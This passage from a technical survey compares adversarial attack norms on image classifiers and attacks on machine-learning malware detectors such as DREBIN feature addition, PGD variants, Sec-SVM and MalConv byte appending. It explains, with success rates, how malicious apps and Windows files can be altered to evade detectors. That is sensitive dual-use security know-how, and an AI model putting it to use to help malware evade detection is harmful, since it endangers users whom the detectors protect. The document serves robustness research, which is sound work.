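The L∞ attack had a much smaller advantage over repeated sign steps. With random targets on CIFAR-10, it needed an average change of 0.013 per value, and the iterative sign method needed 0.014. When each attack could use the easiest wrong label, the sign method did better, at 0.0078 against 0.0092, despite the claim in the paper's abstract that the new attacks were never worse. A single sign step was far weaker and reached random targets on only 2% of the ImageNet photographs. Fixed-amplitude steps were already close to the best available method under L∞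 if the attack took several.

### Norms between L1 and L2

Lp norms with p between 1 and 2 concentrate the change more than L2 does, but still spread it over more than one dimension. If one dimension has twice the gradient of another, the best step changes it four times as much at p = 1.5 and about ten times as much at p = 1.3.

In *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary ℓp Norms in Adversarial Attacks*, Eilers, Duhme and Jiang (2026) looked for the value of p that makes perturbations both sparse and smooth. In a smooth perturbation, neighbouring pixels change by similar amounts. Researchers often assume that both properties make a perturbation harder to see.

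Comparing norms requires comparable budgets, so Eilers and colleagues matched them by their effect on accuracy. For each combination of model, dataset and p, they chose the ε at which accuracy fell to a third of its value on unaltered images. A model with 90% accuracy would therefore fall to 30% under every norm.

The Hoyer measure and the Gini index are two measures of sparsity that tolerate tiny changes. The Hoyer measure compares the L1 and L2 norms of a perturbation and runs from 0, when all dimensions change equally, to 1, when only one dimension changes. The Gini index, which economists use to measure inequality of wealth, works similarly. Suppose one of ten dimensions changes by 1 and the other nine by 0.01. L0 counts ten changes, the same as for a dense perturbation, while the Hoyer measure is 0.96 and the Gini index is 0.82.

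Two of the three smoothness measures filter the perturbation and compute how much it changes, since filtering barely changes a perturbation that is already smooth. One uses a Gaussian blur and the other uses a filter that removes fine detail. The third predicts each pixel from the values and slopes around it and computes the error.

Eilers and colleagues tested three ResNets, two VGGs, two ViTs and two Swin transformers on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, photographs of flowers in 102 classes, and German traffic signs. They attacked a normally trained and an adversarially trained version of each model, with p running from 1 to 2 in steps of 0.05. At p = 1 they used l1-APGD. For larger p they used Auto-Frank-Wolfe, which repeatedly moves towards the point that is best under a linear approximation of the loss and satisfies both the norm and the box constraint.

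Smoothness rose with p and levelled off at about 1.4. Sparsity peaked near 1.3 and fell most steeply between 1.4 and 1.8. To combine the five measures, Eilers and colleagues rescaled each from 0 to 1 and picked the p that maximized the lowest of the five scores. The best values clustered around 1.3 for the convolutional networks (ResNets and VGGs) and were often between 1.4 and 1.5 for transformers. The best values varied more after adversarial training, and the average for Swin-T v2 rose from 1.3 to 1.7. Overall, Eilers and colleagues recommend p between 1.3 and 1.5.

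The method of combining the measures favours the middle of the range. Each measure scores 0 at its worst value of p, so an endpoint where any measure is at its worst can't have the best combined score. If smoothness is lowest near p = 1 and sparsity is lowest at p = 2, the best compromise must lie between them. The finding that neither L1 nor L2 is optimal is therefore less informative than the curves, which show little gain in smoothness above p = 1.4.

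The smoothness formulas complicate the result because they don't adjust for size. Halving a perturbation makes it count as smoother even if the pattern stays the same. The sparsity peak near p = 1.3 also depends partly on the change of algorithm at p = 1. For most models, l1-APGD altered more pixels than Auto-Frank-Wolfe did at p = 1.01, although one sentence in the paper reports the reverse.

No human viewers took part. The measures describe the pattern of a perturbation, so calling it "harder to see" assumes that sparse, smooth changes are less visible.

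### Whether pixel norms track what people see

Two pictures can look alike and still be far apart in every pixel norm. Shifting a striped shirt sideways by one pixel, for example, can change thousands of values by a large amount. Sharif and colleagues argue in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples* (2018) that two pictures can also be close in a norm without looking alike. In their study, people could assign different labels to two altered thumbnails at the same L0, L2 or L∞ distance from the original.

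In *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019) tested smaller changes on larger pictures. Participants saw a photograph of a panda, a macaw or a cat and strengthened a perturbation step by step until the picture looked just noticeably different. They could go back to the original to compare. The researchers analyzed only the responses of the 42 participants, out of 68, who passed the attention tests.

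If people judged changes by some p-norm, all just-noticeable changes to a photograph would have the same size in that norm. In the cat photograph, the median participant noticed a change to a block of 8 by 12 pixels at 35 grey levels, and a change to a block of 101 by 101 pixels at 12. The first change is 2.9 times as large as the second under L∞, but the second is 3.5 times as large as the first under L2. At p = 3, the second is 1.6 times as large, which fits the paper's finding that the 3-norm came closest to human judgment among the measures it tested.

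In another comparison, Sen and colleagues changed 288 red values in the cat photograph, either at random positions or around the eyes. At the same amplitude, the two changes have the same size in every p-norm. The median participant noticed the scattered change at an amplitude of 62 grey levels and the one around the eyes at 37. No p-norm can account for that difference, because p-norms don't depend on where the changed pixels are.

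The study used only three photographs, and someone who never sees the original would probably notice less. But the norm that best matched human viewers was well outside the recommended range of 1.3 to 1.5. The two studies asked different questions, one about measuring visibility and the other about shaping an attack, but the result is still a reason not to assume that the recommended range is the one people find hardest to notice.

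Later studies show that an L∞ budget only loosely determines visibility. Redgrave and Czajka showed each of 330 people 50 bird photographs and asked whether each photograph was perturbed. Most answers were correct from 4/255 upwards, and over 80% were correct at 8/255. This agrees fairly well with Sen and colleagues' result for a panda image, where the median participant noticed an FGSM perturbation when it averaged about four grey levels per value.

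The conditions made detection easier than it would be in ordinary use. Participants first saw a heavily perturbed example, and their 50 pictures were ten photographs, each shown unaltered and at four levels of perturbation. The detection rates are also harder to interpret because the rate at which people flagged unaltered pictures appears only in a chart.

*Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026), a paper on attacking models that answer questions about images, reports much lower rates. Participants flagged 27.4% of the images altered by its attack at eight grey levels and 42% at 16. These results don't contradict the bird study's, because the attacks, photographs and instructions all differed. Together, the two studies show that a budget of 8/255 doesn't by itself determine whether people will notice a change.

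In a second test, the paper compared four attacks, all with an L∞ budget of 16 grey levels. Ten participants each saw 40 altered images and had to pick the 20 that looked most perturbed. They picked 84% of the images from one attack, 54% from another and about 30% from each of the remaining two. Because everyone had to pick half the images, the average was bound to be 50%, so the figures rank the attacks but don't measure how visible each one is. The ranking still shows that attacks with the same L∞ budget can differ in visibility.

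Redgrave and Czajka conclude that small budgets deserve more attention because people are likely to miss perturbations that small. Their results for undefended models support this. A ResNet-18 that classified 91.67% of CIFAR-10 images correctly fell to 39.15% under AutoAttack at 1/255 and to 0.04% at 4/255. Testing only at 8/255 would not show that the model already fails at these smaller budgets.

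### Learned perceptual distances

LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity) is the best-known alternative to pixel norms that compares pictures inside a neural network. As *GreedyPixel* (2025) explains, LPIPS passes both pictures through a trained network, normalises the internal features at several layers, and takes a weighted sum of the squared differences, so identical pictures have a distance of 0. LPIPS's designers fitted the weights to human judgments.

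LPIPS values are hard to interpret without a reference. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) compares its attack at 8/255, which had an average LPIPS of 0.067, with two other changes to the same images. Saving them as high-quality JPEGs gave 0.006, and cropping two pixels and resizing gave 0.074. The paper therefore calls the perturbation small but does not claim it is invisible.

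The same comparison shows that a pixel norm can exclude a change that is about as large as the attack by LPIPS, such as a small crop and resize. The crop and resize shifts the edges in a picture, which can change many values by far more than eight grey levels, so an L∞ test at 8/255 would usually exclude it.

*RAID* (2025), a set of altered images for testing detectors of AI-generated pictures, reports an average LPIPS of 0.09 at 8/255, 0.24 at 16/255 and 0.40 at 32/255. The standard deviation at 8/255 was 0.07, nearly as large as the average, so LPIPS varied widely between images with the same budget.

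An L1 budget limits the total change but leaves even more freedom in how that change is distributed across values. *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat, 2026) added a limit on the change to any single value. Across 18 combinations of attack and normally trained model, limits of 32/255 or lower preserved a median of 97% of the attack's success and reduced the median largest change by 80%. For l1-APGD on ImageNet photographs, a limit of 4/255 cut the median LPIPS by about 68%.

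An L1 test of an undefended model therefore doesn't need the bright specks that people associate with sparse attacks. But on two models trained against L∞ attacks, l1-APGD lost more than 5% of its success under every limit tried, presumably because the training had already covered small, widespread changes.

A lower LPIPS score doesn't prove that a perturbation is less visible to people. Sen and colleagues found that neither distances between a deep network's internal features nor SSIM, an index of structural similarity, matched their participants' judgments. LPIPS has the advantage of weights fitted to human data, but its score is still a prediction, so a claim that nobody will notice a perturbation needs to be tested with human viewers.

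### Why testers keep using norms

Sen and colleagues surveyed 32 papers and found that 27 used pixel norms, half of them because other papers did. Better reasons to use a norm are that it needs no second network, takes almost no time to compute and produces the same number in every laboratory. The tester can also project onto a norm budget exactly, as PGD does at every step. Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, calls norms convenient to implement and to study mathematically, and Shirian and colleagues say they make comparisons between attacks and models reproducible.

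A robustness test can also use its budget to define a set of inputs for which the correct label stays the same. A model that misclassifies an input in that set has made a mistake, whether or not a person would notice the perturbation. The perturbations then only have to be small enough to preserve the label, and the norm doesn't have to match human vision.

Some norms meet even this weaker requirement better than others. Goodfellow gives the example of a handwritten 7 and 9 that are 3.21 apart in L2 and 19.9 apart in L1. Changing all 784 pixels of the 7 by 0.25, as in the early FGSM tests, moves it a distance of 7 in L2 and 196 in L1. In both norms, the noisy 7 is therefore further from the original than the 9 is. L∞ ranks them correctly, with a distance of 0.25 for the noisy 7 and 0.996 for the 9.

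These arguments justify using norms as a minimum standard. A model's failure within a small budget that clearly preserves the label would still count as a failure under a better measure of perception. Passing the test, however, doesn't show that the model can handle a crop, a rotation or any other change outside the budget. Carlini and Wagner took a similar position in 2016, using all three metrics but saying that none of them is a perfect measure of human perception.

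### Rounding to whole grey levels

Attacks usually treat pixel values as continuous, but saving the altered image as an ordinary 8-bit file rounds them, which erases any change of less than half a grey level. The smallest nonzero L∞ perturbation that such a file can hold is 1/255. Carlini and Wagner's L∞ attack could give an ImageNet photograph any desired label with a perturbation no larger than that.

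Rounding is more likely to undo L2 perturbations because they can be small everywhere. Carlini and Wagner's untargeted attacks on ImageNet had an average L2 length of 0.32, which is only 0.16 of a grey level per value if spread evenly over the 268,203 values in each image. They therefore rounded every result and, if that undid the attack, changed individual pixels by whole levels until it worked again.

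*DMS* ("Do More Steps", 2024) found that, without that repair, only 24.59% of the adversarial examples from the Carlini and Wagner attack still worked after rounding, compared with 96.07% of those from PGD. The test used ImageNet photographs and the Inception-v3 network. PGD had a maximum perturbation of 0.3, or about 76 grey levels, so the comparison probably exaggerates how well its examples would survive rounding at 8/255.

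Always rounding down did much less damage to the Carlini and Wagner examples, leaving 82.00% of them successful. This is probably because it enlarges small decreases to a whole grey level, although it still removes small increases. If the attack lowers a pixel from 100 to 99.7, ordinary rounding restores it to 100, while rounding down takes it to 99, more than tripling the change.

*DMS* uses the gradient to round each pixel value in the direction that increases the loss. If the attack still fails, a second stage adjusts selected pixels by one more level. The first stage alone raised the success rate from 24.59% to 96.32%, and the two together raised it to 97.59%.

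This recovers the attack by making the perturbation larger. If every value of an Inception-v3 input changes by one grey level instead of 0.3, the perturbation's L2 length rises from about 0.61 to 2.03. A tester who reports the distance before rounding but the success rate after it would make the model look weaker than it is. If the L∞ budget is a whole number of grey levels, the first stage can't exceed it, because the edges of the budget are themselves whole values.

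Fixed-amplitude steps can avoid rounding errors when an adversarial image is saved. If PGD starts at an 8-bit image and uses a step of 2/255 with a budget of 8/255, every pixel value it visits is a whole grey level, so saving the image does not change it. A random start or a step of ε/10 produces fractional grey levels.

Minimum-norm attacks are generally fragile because the model only just misclassifies the images they produce. When Shirian and colleagues clipped finished L1 perturbations to 16/255 on a CIFAR-10 model, one minimum-norm attack's success fell to 3.83%, compared with about 92% when the attack applied the limit throughout its search. Rounding changes an image much less than this clipping does, but it can undo an attack in the same way, so an attack's success depends on the label the model gives the saved file.

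## Malware detectors that use yes-or-no features

A pixel value in an 8-bit image can change by as little as 1/255 of the brightness range. Many malware detectors use features that are either 0 or 1, so any change to a feature spans its full range. An attack on such a detector has to choose which features to flip.

The usual test case is DREBIN, a public dataset of Android apps. In *Adversarial Perturbations Against Deep Neural Networks for Malware Classification* (2016), Grosse, Papernot and colleagues count 129,013 apps in it, 5,560 of them malicious. Its 545,333 features record whether an app requests a certain permission, makes a certain system call or contains a certain web address, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. Nearly all the values are 0, since the average app has 48 of the features and the average malicious app has 62.

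### Binary features and the four metrics

Changing a binary feature always changes its value by 1. If an attack changes k features, the perturbation has size k in both L0 and L1, √k in L2, and 1 in L∞ regardless of k.

| Features changed | L0 | L1 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 3.16 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 31.6 | 1 |

When each feature is either 0 or 1, an L∞ budget below 1 allows no change, and a budget of 1 allows every possible vector. Podschwadt and Takabi (2019), in *Effectiveness of Adversarial Examples and Defenses for Malware Classification*, prefer L0 for this reason. L1 or L2 would work equally well, because an L0 limit of 25, an L1 limit of 25 and an L2 limit of 5 all allow the same binary vectors. These three metrics differ only when an attack searches through fractional values before reaching a binary vector, because each metric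 then gives a different gradient step.

The box constraint can also prevent an attack from removing features, which it doesn't do for images. Removing a feature may break the program, so many testers allow only additions. In *Do Gradient-based Explanations Tell Anything About Adversarial Robustness to Android Malware?*, Melis, Scalas and colleagues (2020) set each feature's lower bound to its original value, so a feature can change from 0 to 1 but not from 1 to 0.

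With this rule, every absent feature can increase by exactly 1, so the difficulty that Croce and Hein found with pixels near the end of their range does not arise. To first order, the best attack with a budget of k adds the k absent features with the largest positive loss gradients.

### Adding one feature at a time

Grosse and colleagues adapted the saliency-map attack to these vectors. Their version repeats three steps:

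1. Compute the gradient of the "benign" probability with respect to every feature.
2. Among the absent features that the tester allows, find the one with the largest positive gradient and set it to 1.
3. Stop if the detector now labels the app benign, or if the attack has used up its budget of 20 features.

Because there are only two classes, the attack doesn't need the original attack's separate score for the other classes. It may change only features from the manifest, the file in which an app declares its components and permissions. This restriction is meant to preserve the app's behaviour, but a changed feature vector may still not match a working program.

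A feature budget makes more sense measured against the usual number of features in an app than against the length of the vector. The budget of 20 is tiny compared with 545,333 dimensions, but it's a third of the number of features in the average malicious app. Grosse and colleagues chose it so that an app of average size would stay within the normal range. The average malicious app has 62 features and would have 82 after 20 additions, and a quarter of DREBIN's malicious apps already have about 83 or more.

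Steps of amplitude 1 also make the gradient less reliable. Suppose that raising a feature from 0 lowers the malware score at a rate of 1 until the feature reaches 0.5, and then raises the score at a rate of 3. Based on the gradient at 0, adding the feature should lower the score by 1, but it raises the score by 1. An attack on an image could take a step of 0.1 and compute a new gradient. Grosse and colleagues say they would also prefer small changes, but the features must stay binary, so the attack can only compute a new gradient after adding a whole feature.

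The preprint reports attacks on 35 small neural networks and measures the share of previously detected malware that each network then labelled benign. It gives the highest share as 85% in the introduction, 80% in the conclusion and 84.05% in the results. The 84.05% came from a network with two layers of 10 neurons, trained on batches that were half malware. When malware made up 40% of each batch, the share for the same design was 55.88%.

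Across all 35 networks, the rates range from 35% to 84%, with a median of 65%. *Adversarial Examples for Malware Detection*, the 2017 version by Grosse and colleagues, reports 63% of all malware samples. That makes 63% a better summary than 85%, which is the best case rounded up. The attack added an average of 10.5 to 17.8 features, depending on the network.

These detectors were good but not exceptional. The design that Grosse and colleagues preferred, with two layers of 200 neurons, was about 98% accurate and missed about 7% of malware even when not under attack. Only 4.3% of the apps were malicious, so labelling every app benign would have been 95.7% accurate.

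### Rounding a sign step

An L∞ budget is useless for binary features, but sign steps can still guide a search. The tester treats the features as continuous, takes many small sign steps, and rounds the result to 0s and 1s. *Adversarial Deep Learning for Robust Detection of Binary Encoded Malware* (Al-Dujaili, Huang and colleagues, 2018) applies this method to Windows programs, using 22,761 features that each record whether a program uses a particular Windows function.

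They took 50 steps of 0.02, just enough to move a feature from 0 to 1 if its gradient favours addition every time. They tried two ways of rounding:

- **Fixed threshold:** a feature becomes 1 if its final value is above a threshold that is the same for all features.
- **Random threshold:** each feature gets its own threshold, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, so a feature that ends at 0.3 becomes 1 with a probability of 0.3.

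Either way, any feature the program started with stays at 1. If the rounded vector has a lower loss than the original, the attack returns the original.

Al-Dujaili and colleagues also designed two attacks that move directly between binary vectors. Bit Gradient Ascent adds every absent feature whose gradient is at least ‖g‖₂/√n, the root mean square of the gradient components. Bit Coordinate Ascent changes only the feature that would most increase the loss, as estimated by the gradient. Both recompute the gradient after each step and return the vector with the highest loss among those they visited.

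Suppose all four features are absent and the gradient stays at the earlier value of (4, −3, 1, 0.5) throughout. Sign steps with rounding add the first, third and fourth features, even though the fourth's gradient component is an eighth the size of the first's. Bit Gradient Ascent has a threshold of √26.25/√4 ≈ 2.56, so it adds only the first. Bit Coordinate Ascent also starts with the first.

Podschwadt and Takabi ran the same attacks on two smaller Android detectors. One used 500 features selected from DREBIN, and the other used 330 permission features from only 398 apps. The table shows the share of malware that each normally trained detector missed.

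| Attack | Windows, 22,761 features | DREBIN, 500 features | Permissions, 330 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.1% | 5.6% | 11.7% |
| Sign steps, fixed threshold | 99.7% | 15.0% | 100% |
| Sign steps, random threshold | 99.7% | 15.0% | 100% |
| Bit Gradient Ascent | 99.7% | 5.6% | 11.7% |
| Bit Coordinate Ascent | 41.7% | 12.7% | 13.7% |
| Grosse and colleagues' attack | 99.7% | 32.8% | 100% |

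The 99.7% for sign steps isn't comparable with the 63% that Grosse and colleagues published. Al-Dujaili and colleagues set no limit on the number of added features, so the result doesn't show how many changes the detector could withstand. The rounding rule made no difference on any of these undefended detectors.

Bit Coordinate Ascent did far worse than the attack by Grosse and colleagues on the Windows detector. This is odd because the two attacks should nearly always choose the same feature. With two classes, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss equals the gradient of the benign probability, divided by the malicious probability. This division scales every component equally, so it doesn't change their order.

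One possible explanation is that the formula Al-Dujaili and colleagues print ranks every feature, including those the program already has. If the most helpful change would be to remove an original feature, the formula removes it and then puts it back, because original features have to stay. This leaves the vector unchanged, so the attack repeats the same useless change at every remaining step. Grosse and colleagues avoid this by ranking only absent features.

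Later results fit that explanation. *A Framework for Enhancing Deep Neural Networks Against Adversarial Malware* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2020) describes Bit Coordinate Ascent as an attack that only turns 0s into 1s. In its tests, an adversarially trained detector was 61.13% accurate under that attack and 60.75% accurate under the attack by Grosse and colleagues. The 41.7% on Windows programs therefore probably reflects a flaw in the attack rather than robustness in the detector. Bit Gradient Ascent may have a similar problem, because large gradients on features that are already present raise its threshold. That might be why it did no better than leaving the malware unchanged on the two smaller detectors.

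Podschwadt and Takabi's tests also show that changing more features doesn't by itself make an attack stronger. On the DREBIN detector, an attack using a generative neural network changed an average of 227 of the 500 features, and the detector still caught every altered app. Adding randomly chosen benign-looking features raised the miss rate only from 5.6% to 6.0%. The greedy attack, with at most 25 changes, raised it to 32.8%.

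### PGD under L1, L2 and L∞

Li and colleagues compared three versions of PGD on the same kind of detector, a network with two layers of 160 neurons. They kept DREBIN's 10,000 most frequent features. The L1 version changes only the feature with the largest gradient, the L2 version moves along the normalised gradient, and the L∞ version takes sign steps. After the last step, each version rounds every feature to its nearest allowed value. Unlike Grosse and colleagues, they also let the attacks remove some features.

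In *Adversarial Deep Ensemble*, Li and Li (2020) repeated the comparison with up to 1,000 steps for the L2 and L∞ versions. They added a second dataset of apps from the second half of 2017, taken from AndroZoo, an archive of Android apps. Each test used 800 malicious apps. The table gives the share that the undefended detector still caught under attack. Without an attack, it caught about 97%.

| Test | PGD, L1 | PGD, L2 | PGD, L∞ |
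|---|---|---|---|
| DREBIN, Li and colleagues | 0% | 3.00% | 0% |
| DREBIN, attack computed on a substitute model | 0.25% | 58.63% | 0.25% |
| DREBIN, Li and Li | 0% | 0.63% | 0% |
| AndroZoo, Li and Li | 22.63% | 51.13% | 22.63% |

On DREBIN, the L1 and L∞ versions look equally strong by success rate, but success rates don't measure how much an attack changed. Li and Li report that PGD with L∞ steps altered an average of 2,772.87 features per app, while their version of the saliency-map attack, which adds one feature at a time, altered 4.48. Both attacks reduced the detector's accuracy to 0%, and both had an L∞ perturbation size of 1.

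The sign step produces so many changes because it moves every feature at the same speed. A feature that barely affects the loss reaches the rounding threshold as quickly as the most important one, as long as its gradient keeps the same sign. Li and Li let their attacks keep raising the loss after fooling the detector, with no limit on the number of features changed, so 2,773 isn't the number of changes the attack needed.

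The L2 version was the weakest in all four tests, especially when the attack used a substitute model. Neither paper explains why. Rounding may be part of the reason, since an L2 step leaves features at fractional values. If the search fools the detector by raising ten features to 0.45 each, rounding to the nearest value returns all ten to 0 and undoes the attack. A full L1 step of size 1 avoids this because it adds a whole feature.

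PGD seems to fail differently on AndroZoo. The L1 and L∞ versions each left 181 of the 800 malware apps detected (22.63%). Choosing the best PGD attack for each app left the same number, so the same 181 apps must have stayed detected under both versions. But a gradient-free attack that made each app's features resemble those of benign apps left none of the 800 detected.

Those 181 apps were therefore not robust. Most likely, the detector classified them with such high confidence that their gradients were too small to use. If Li and Li had run only these PGD attacks, the detector would have appeared to catch more than a fifth of the altered apps.

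One change to an app can also alter several features, so the number of changed features may overstate the number of separate changes. In DREBIN, the group of features for permissions an app actually uses depends on the permissions it requests and the restricted system calls it makes, so one change can alter features in more than one group. Li and colleagues allow no direct changes to the dependent group. In another dataset they used, features describe sequences of up to three system calls, so inserting one call changes several features.

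Li and colleagues rescanned 54,829 of DREBIN's supposedly benign apps and removed the 12,496 that at least one virus scanner flagged. Their results are also harder to compare with those of Grosse and colleagues, who used a different version of the dataset. The original labels date from before 2015. These experiments are good evidence about how attacks behave on small networks with binary features, but weak evidence about how well a current commercial detector would perform.

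### Evenly spread weights as a defence

A linear detector shows why adding a few features can be enough to evade detection. Its score is w·x + b, where w holds one weight per feature and b is a constant. A higher score means the app looks more malicious, so an attack that only adds features targets absent ones with large negative weights, which lower the score the most.

Suppose a malicious app passes as benign once its score has fallen by 2, and an attacker can add up to ten features to it. Detector A gives one of these features a weight of −2 and the other nine a weight of −0.1 each. Detector B gives all ten a weight of −0.29 each. The weights add up to −2.9 in both detectors.

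| Change to the app's features | Fall in A's score | Fall in B's score |
|---|---|---|
| Add the most useful feature | 2.00 | 0.29 |
| Add the six most useful | 2.50 | 1.74 |
| Add the seven most useful | 2.60 | 2.03 |
| Raise all ten by 0.5 | 1.45 | 1.45 |
| Add all ten | 2.90 | 2.90 |

Adding one feature defeats detector A, while defeating B takes seven. A fractional L∞ test gives the same result for both, because raising every feature by the same amount lowers the score by that amount times the sum of the weights. The effect of the best single addition depends only on the largest weight, as the dual norms imply. A tester who raised all ten features by 0.5 would conclude that both detectors had withstood the attack, even though an app either has a permission or doesn't.

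Rounding that fractional vector doesn't give a fair comparison either. A fixed threshold just above 0.5 adds no features, so neither detector fails, while one just below 0.5 adds all ten, and both fail. A random threshold for each feature does separate the detectors. Each feature then has an even chance of being added, so A fails half the time, whenever the −2 feature is added. B fails only if at least seven of the ten features are added, which happens about 17% of the time.

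Evenly spread weights resist sparse attacks because they limit how much each added feature can lower the score. If no available feature has a weight below −c, lowering the score by M takes at least M/c additions. For B, M/c is 2/0.29 ≈ 6.9, so an attacker needs at least seven additions. Shrinking all the weights in proportion would not help. If A's weights and constant were halved, the app's score would need to fall by only 1, and adding the strongest feature would still be enough.

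Demontis and colleagues turned this idea into a defence called Sec-SVM. It modifies the linear support vector machine (SVM), the kind of detector that DREBIN originally used. According to Melis and colleagues, sparse attacks could fool the original detector by adding a negligible number of features. Sec-SVM chooses its weights by solving

minimise ½‖w‖₂² + C · Σ max(0, 1 − yⱼf(xⱼ)), with every weight between a lower and an upper bound

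Here f(xⱼ) is the score of training app j, and yⱼ is 1 for malware and −1 for a benign app. The sum penalises apps that are on the wrong side of the boundary or too close to it, and C sets how much this penalty counts. An ordinary SVM minimises the same expression without the bounds. The first term already discourages large weights because it grows with the sum of their squares, which is 4.09 in detector A and 0.84 in detector B. But without the bounds, training can still produce a large weight if that reduces the errors enough.

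The drawback is that the detector can't rely heavily on any one feature, even an informative one. Bounds on the positive weights can also lower the scores of malicious apps, which reduces M and offsets part of the gain. The bounds therefore have to spread the evidence over many features while keeping malware far from the boundary.

Melis and colleagues looked for a more general link between evenness and robustness by testing five detectors, including Sec-SVM and a nonlinear SVM, on two large sets of Android apps. For each app, they used explanation methods to estimate how much each feature contributed to the decision, then measured how evenly the contributions were spread. Detectors with more even contributions tended to be more robust to sparse attacks.

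The result depended on the explanation method. The raw gradient did not reliably indicate robustness. Multiplying the gradient by the feature values worked much better, as did Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path to the input. For a linear detector, the raw gradient is the weight vector, so it is the same for every app and includes all the features an app doesn't have. Multiplying by the feature values leaves only the features that are present. A correlation across five detectors doesn't prove that evenness causes robustness, but the bound of M/c gives a clear reason to expect it in the linear case.

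Grosse and colleagues found some indirect support in neural networks. Training their detector on fewer features usually made it easier to attack, although they had expected the opposite because the attacker would have fewer features to choose from. When they kept only the features most informative about the label, up to about 1,600 of them, the attack succeeded at least 70% of the time, compared with 62% on the full set. It also needed fewer additions, about 12.5 on average instead of 15. They concluded that each remaining feature had more influence on the decision.

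Their most striking result is harder to interpret. Training only on manifest features raised the attack's success rate to as much as 99%, even though 233,727 features remained. But the attack could add only manifest features. Training on these alone removed all the evidence from the app's code, which the attack couldn't change, so the detector lost its best-protected features whether or not its weights became less even.

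Podschwadt and Takabi suggest the reverse, that selecting 500 features may have made their DREBIN detector harder to attack by leaving the attacker fewer useful changes. Their only comparison is with a detector for a different set of apps, so it can't separate the effect of feature selection from the effect of using different apps. The effect of feature selection probably depends on which features remain and which of them an attacker can change.

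If the attacker can't add the feature weighted −2, the other nine features lower linear detector A's score by only 0.9 in total, so no combination of them defeats it. If the attacker can't add one of linear detector B's ten features, seven of the remaining nine are still enough to defeat it. A is therefore safer than B when its −2 feature can't be added, even though its weights are less even.

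## Raw bytes, tables, sound and text

A sign step moves every dimension by the same amplitude, so it makes sense only if a unit of change means about the same thing in each dimension. This is roughly true of pixels, because one grey level is a small change in brightness anywhere in a picture. It isn't true of the bytes of a program, the columns of a table or the words of a sentence.

### Bytes are codes

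A byte has a value from 0 to 255, like an 8-bit pixel. Any pixel value in that range gives a valid picture, but an arbitrary change to one byte can break a program, as Park and Yener (2020) point out in *A survey on practical adversarial examples for malware classifiers*. Byte values are codes, so 65 is no closer in meaning to 66 than to 200. In stored text, 65 stands for the letter A and 66 for B, while in program code the same two values can stand for instructions.

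Rosenberg, Shabtai and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain*, describe the same problem for detectors that read the sequence of system functions a program calls. They ask whether WriteFile, which writes to a file, is closer to ReadFile, a different operation on the same medium, or to RegSetValueEx, a similar operation on a different medium, and the answer is not obvious.

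Detectors that read raw bytes don't compute with the bytes' numeric codes directly. MalConv, the network that most of the research attacks, looks up each byte in a table and replaces it with a vector of eight numbers. It learns these vectors during training, so two bytes can have similar vectors even if their codes are far apart. The lookup has no derivative with respect to the code, but the network's output has a gradient with respect to the eight numbers, so an attack can take a step in the space of these vectors.

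The step almost always ends at a point that isn't in the embedding table. Each byte in a file must have one of 256 values, so the attack has to map the point back to the vector for one of them. Suciu, Coull and Johns (2018), in *Exploring Adversarial Examples in Malware Detection*, take one sign step and choose the byte whose vector is nearest in Euclidean distance.

Suppose each byte has two numbers in the table instead of eight. The current byte is at (0, 0), byte P at (0.9, 0.9) and byte Q at (3, 0.6), and the loss rises fastest in the direction (1, 0.2). A sign step of amplitude 0.4 ends at (0.4, 0.4), which is still closest to the current byte, so nothing changes. A step of 0.5 ends closest to P, so the byte changes. Both numbers then change by 0.9, because the table, not the amplitude, determines how far the byte moves.

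In *Adversarial Malware Binaries*, Kolosnjaji, Demontis and colleagues (2018) instead draw a line from the current vector in the direction that helps the attack, and choose the byte closest to that line among those that lie ahead. In the example, this is Q, which is exactly on the line but more than three units away. This rule follows the gradient's direction better than the sign step does, but it has no amplitude, and the original gradient may be a poor guide to the loss over such a distance.

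### Tests of detectors that read raw bytes

Kolosnjaji and colleagues tested their attack on 200 malicious Windows files. It could append at most 10,000 bytes to each file and change nothing else, so the budget was an L0 limit on bytes. When the attack appended all 10,000 bytes, 60% of the files evaded MalConv. Appending random bytes had little effect.

The paper describes 10,000 bytes as less than 1% of the input, but the input had a fixed length of one million bytes, which for a short file is mostly padding. Adding 10,000 bytes to a 100,000-byte file increases its size by 10%. The detector was also weak. It was trained on only about 6,600 files and caught 85% of malware on average, with large differences between training runs.

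Suciu and colleagues repeated the test on a much larger scale. They compared three MalConv models: one trained on 8,598 files (to resemble the earlier study), one on 900,000 files from the public EMBER dataset, and one on 12.5 million files. They attacked 400 malicious files with a single sign step. The table gives the share that evaded each model.

| Bytes appended | 8,598 training files | 900,000 training files | 12.5 million training files |
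|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1% | 13% | 13% |
| 2,000 | 2% | 18% | 30% |
| 5,000 | 2% | 26% | 52% |
| 10,000 | 1% | 33% | 71% |

The model with the most training data was the easiest to fool, although it was 89% accurate on the test files, compared with 73% for the model with the least. Suciu and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, that a model trained on more data learns more about sequences of bytes, which makes a single gradient more informative. The result shows that a robustness figure for a model trained on little data can be far too optimistic.

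MalConv's design also helps explain the high success rate. The network divides a file into windows of 500 bytes, and each of its 128 filters keeps only its strongest response across the file. At most 128 windows can therefore affect the decision. Adding 10,000 bytes fills 20 windows, and if these produce stronger responses than the original windows, they replace part of the original evidence.

When Suciu and colleagues tried to reproduce the 60% result, their version of the earlier attack fooled the detector on none of the files, though they represented padding differently. They noticed that some bytes kept cycling through the same values, much as pixels do when PGD takes fixed steps. The 60% figure is therefore best read as an early result on one small detector.

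A later test allows a more direct look at the step's amplitude. Mummaneni, Aryal and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Malware are Born Equally*, collected 13,971 malicious Windows files and attacked the 8,107 that a pre-trained MalConv detected. With 1,024 appended bytes, repeated sign steps evaded detection for 43% of these files and plain gradient descent for 12%. The success of the sign steps depended heavily on their amplitude:

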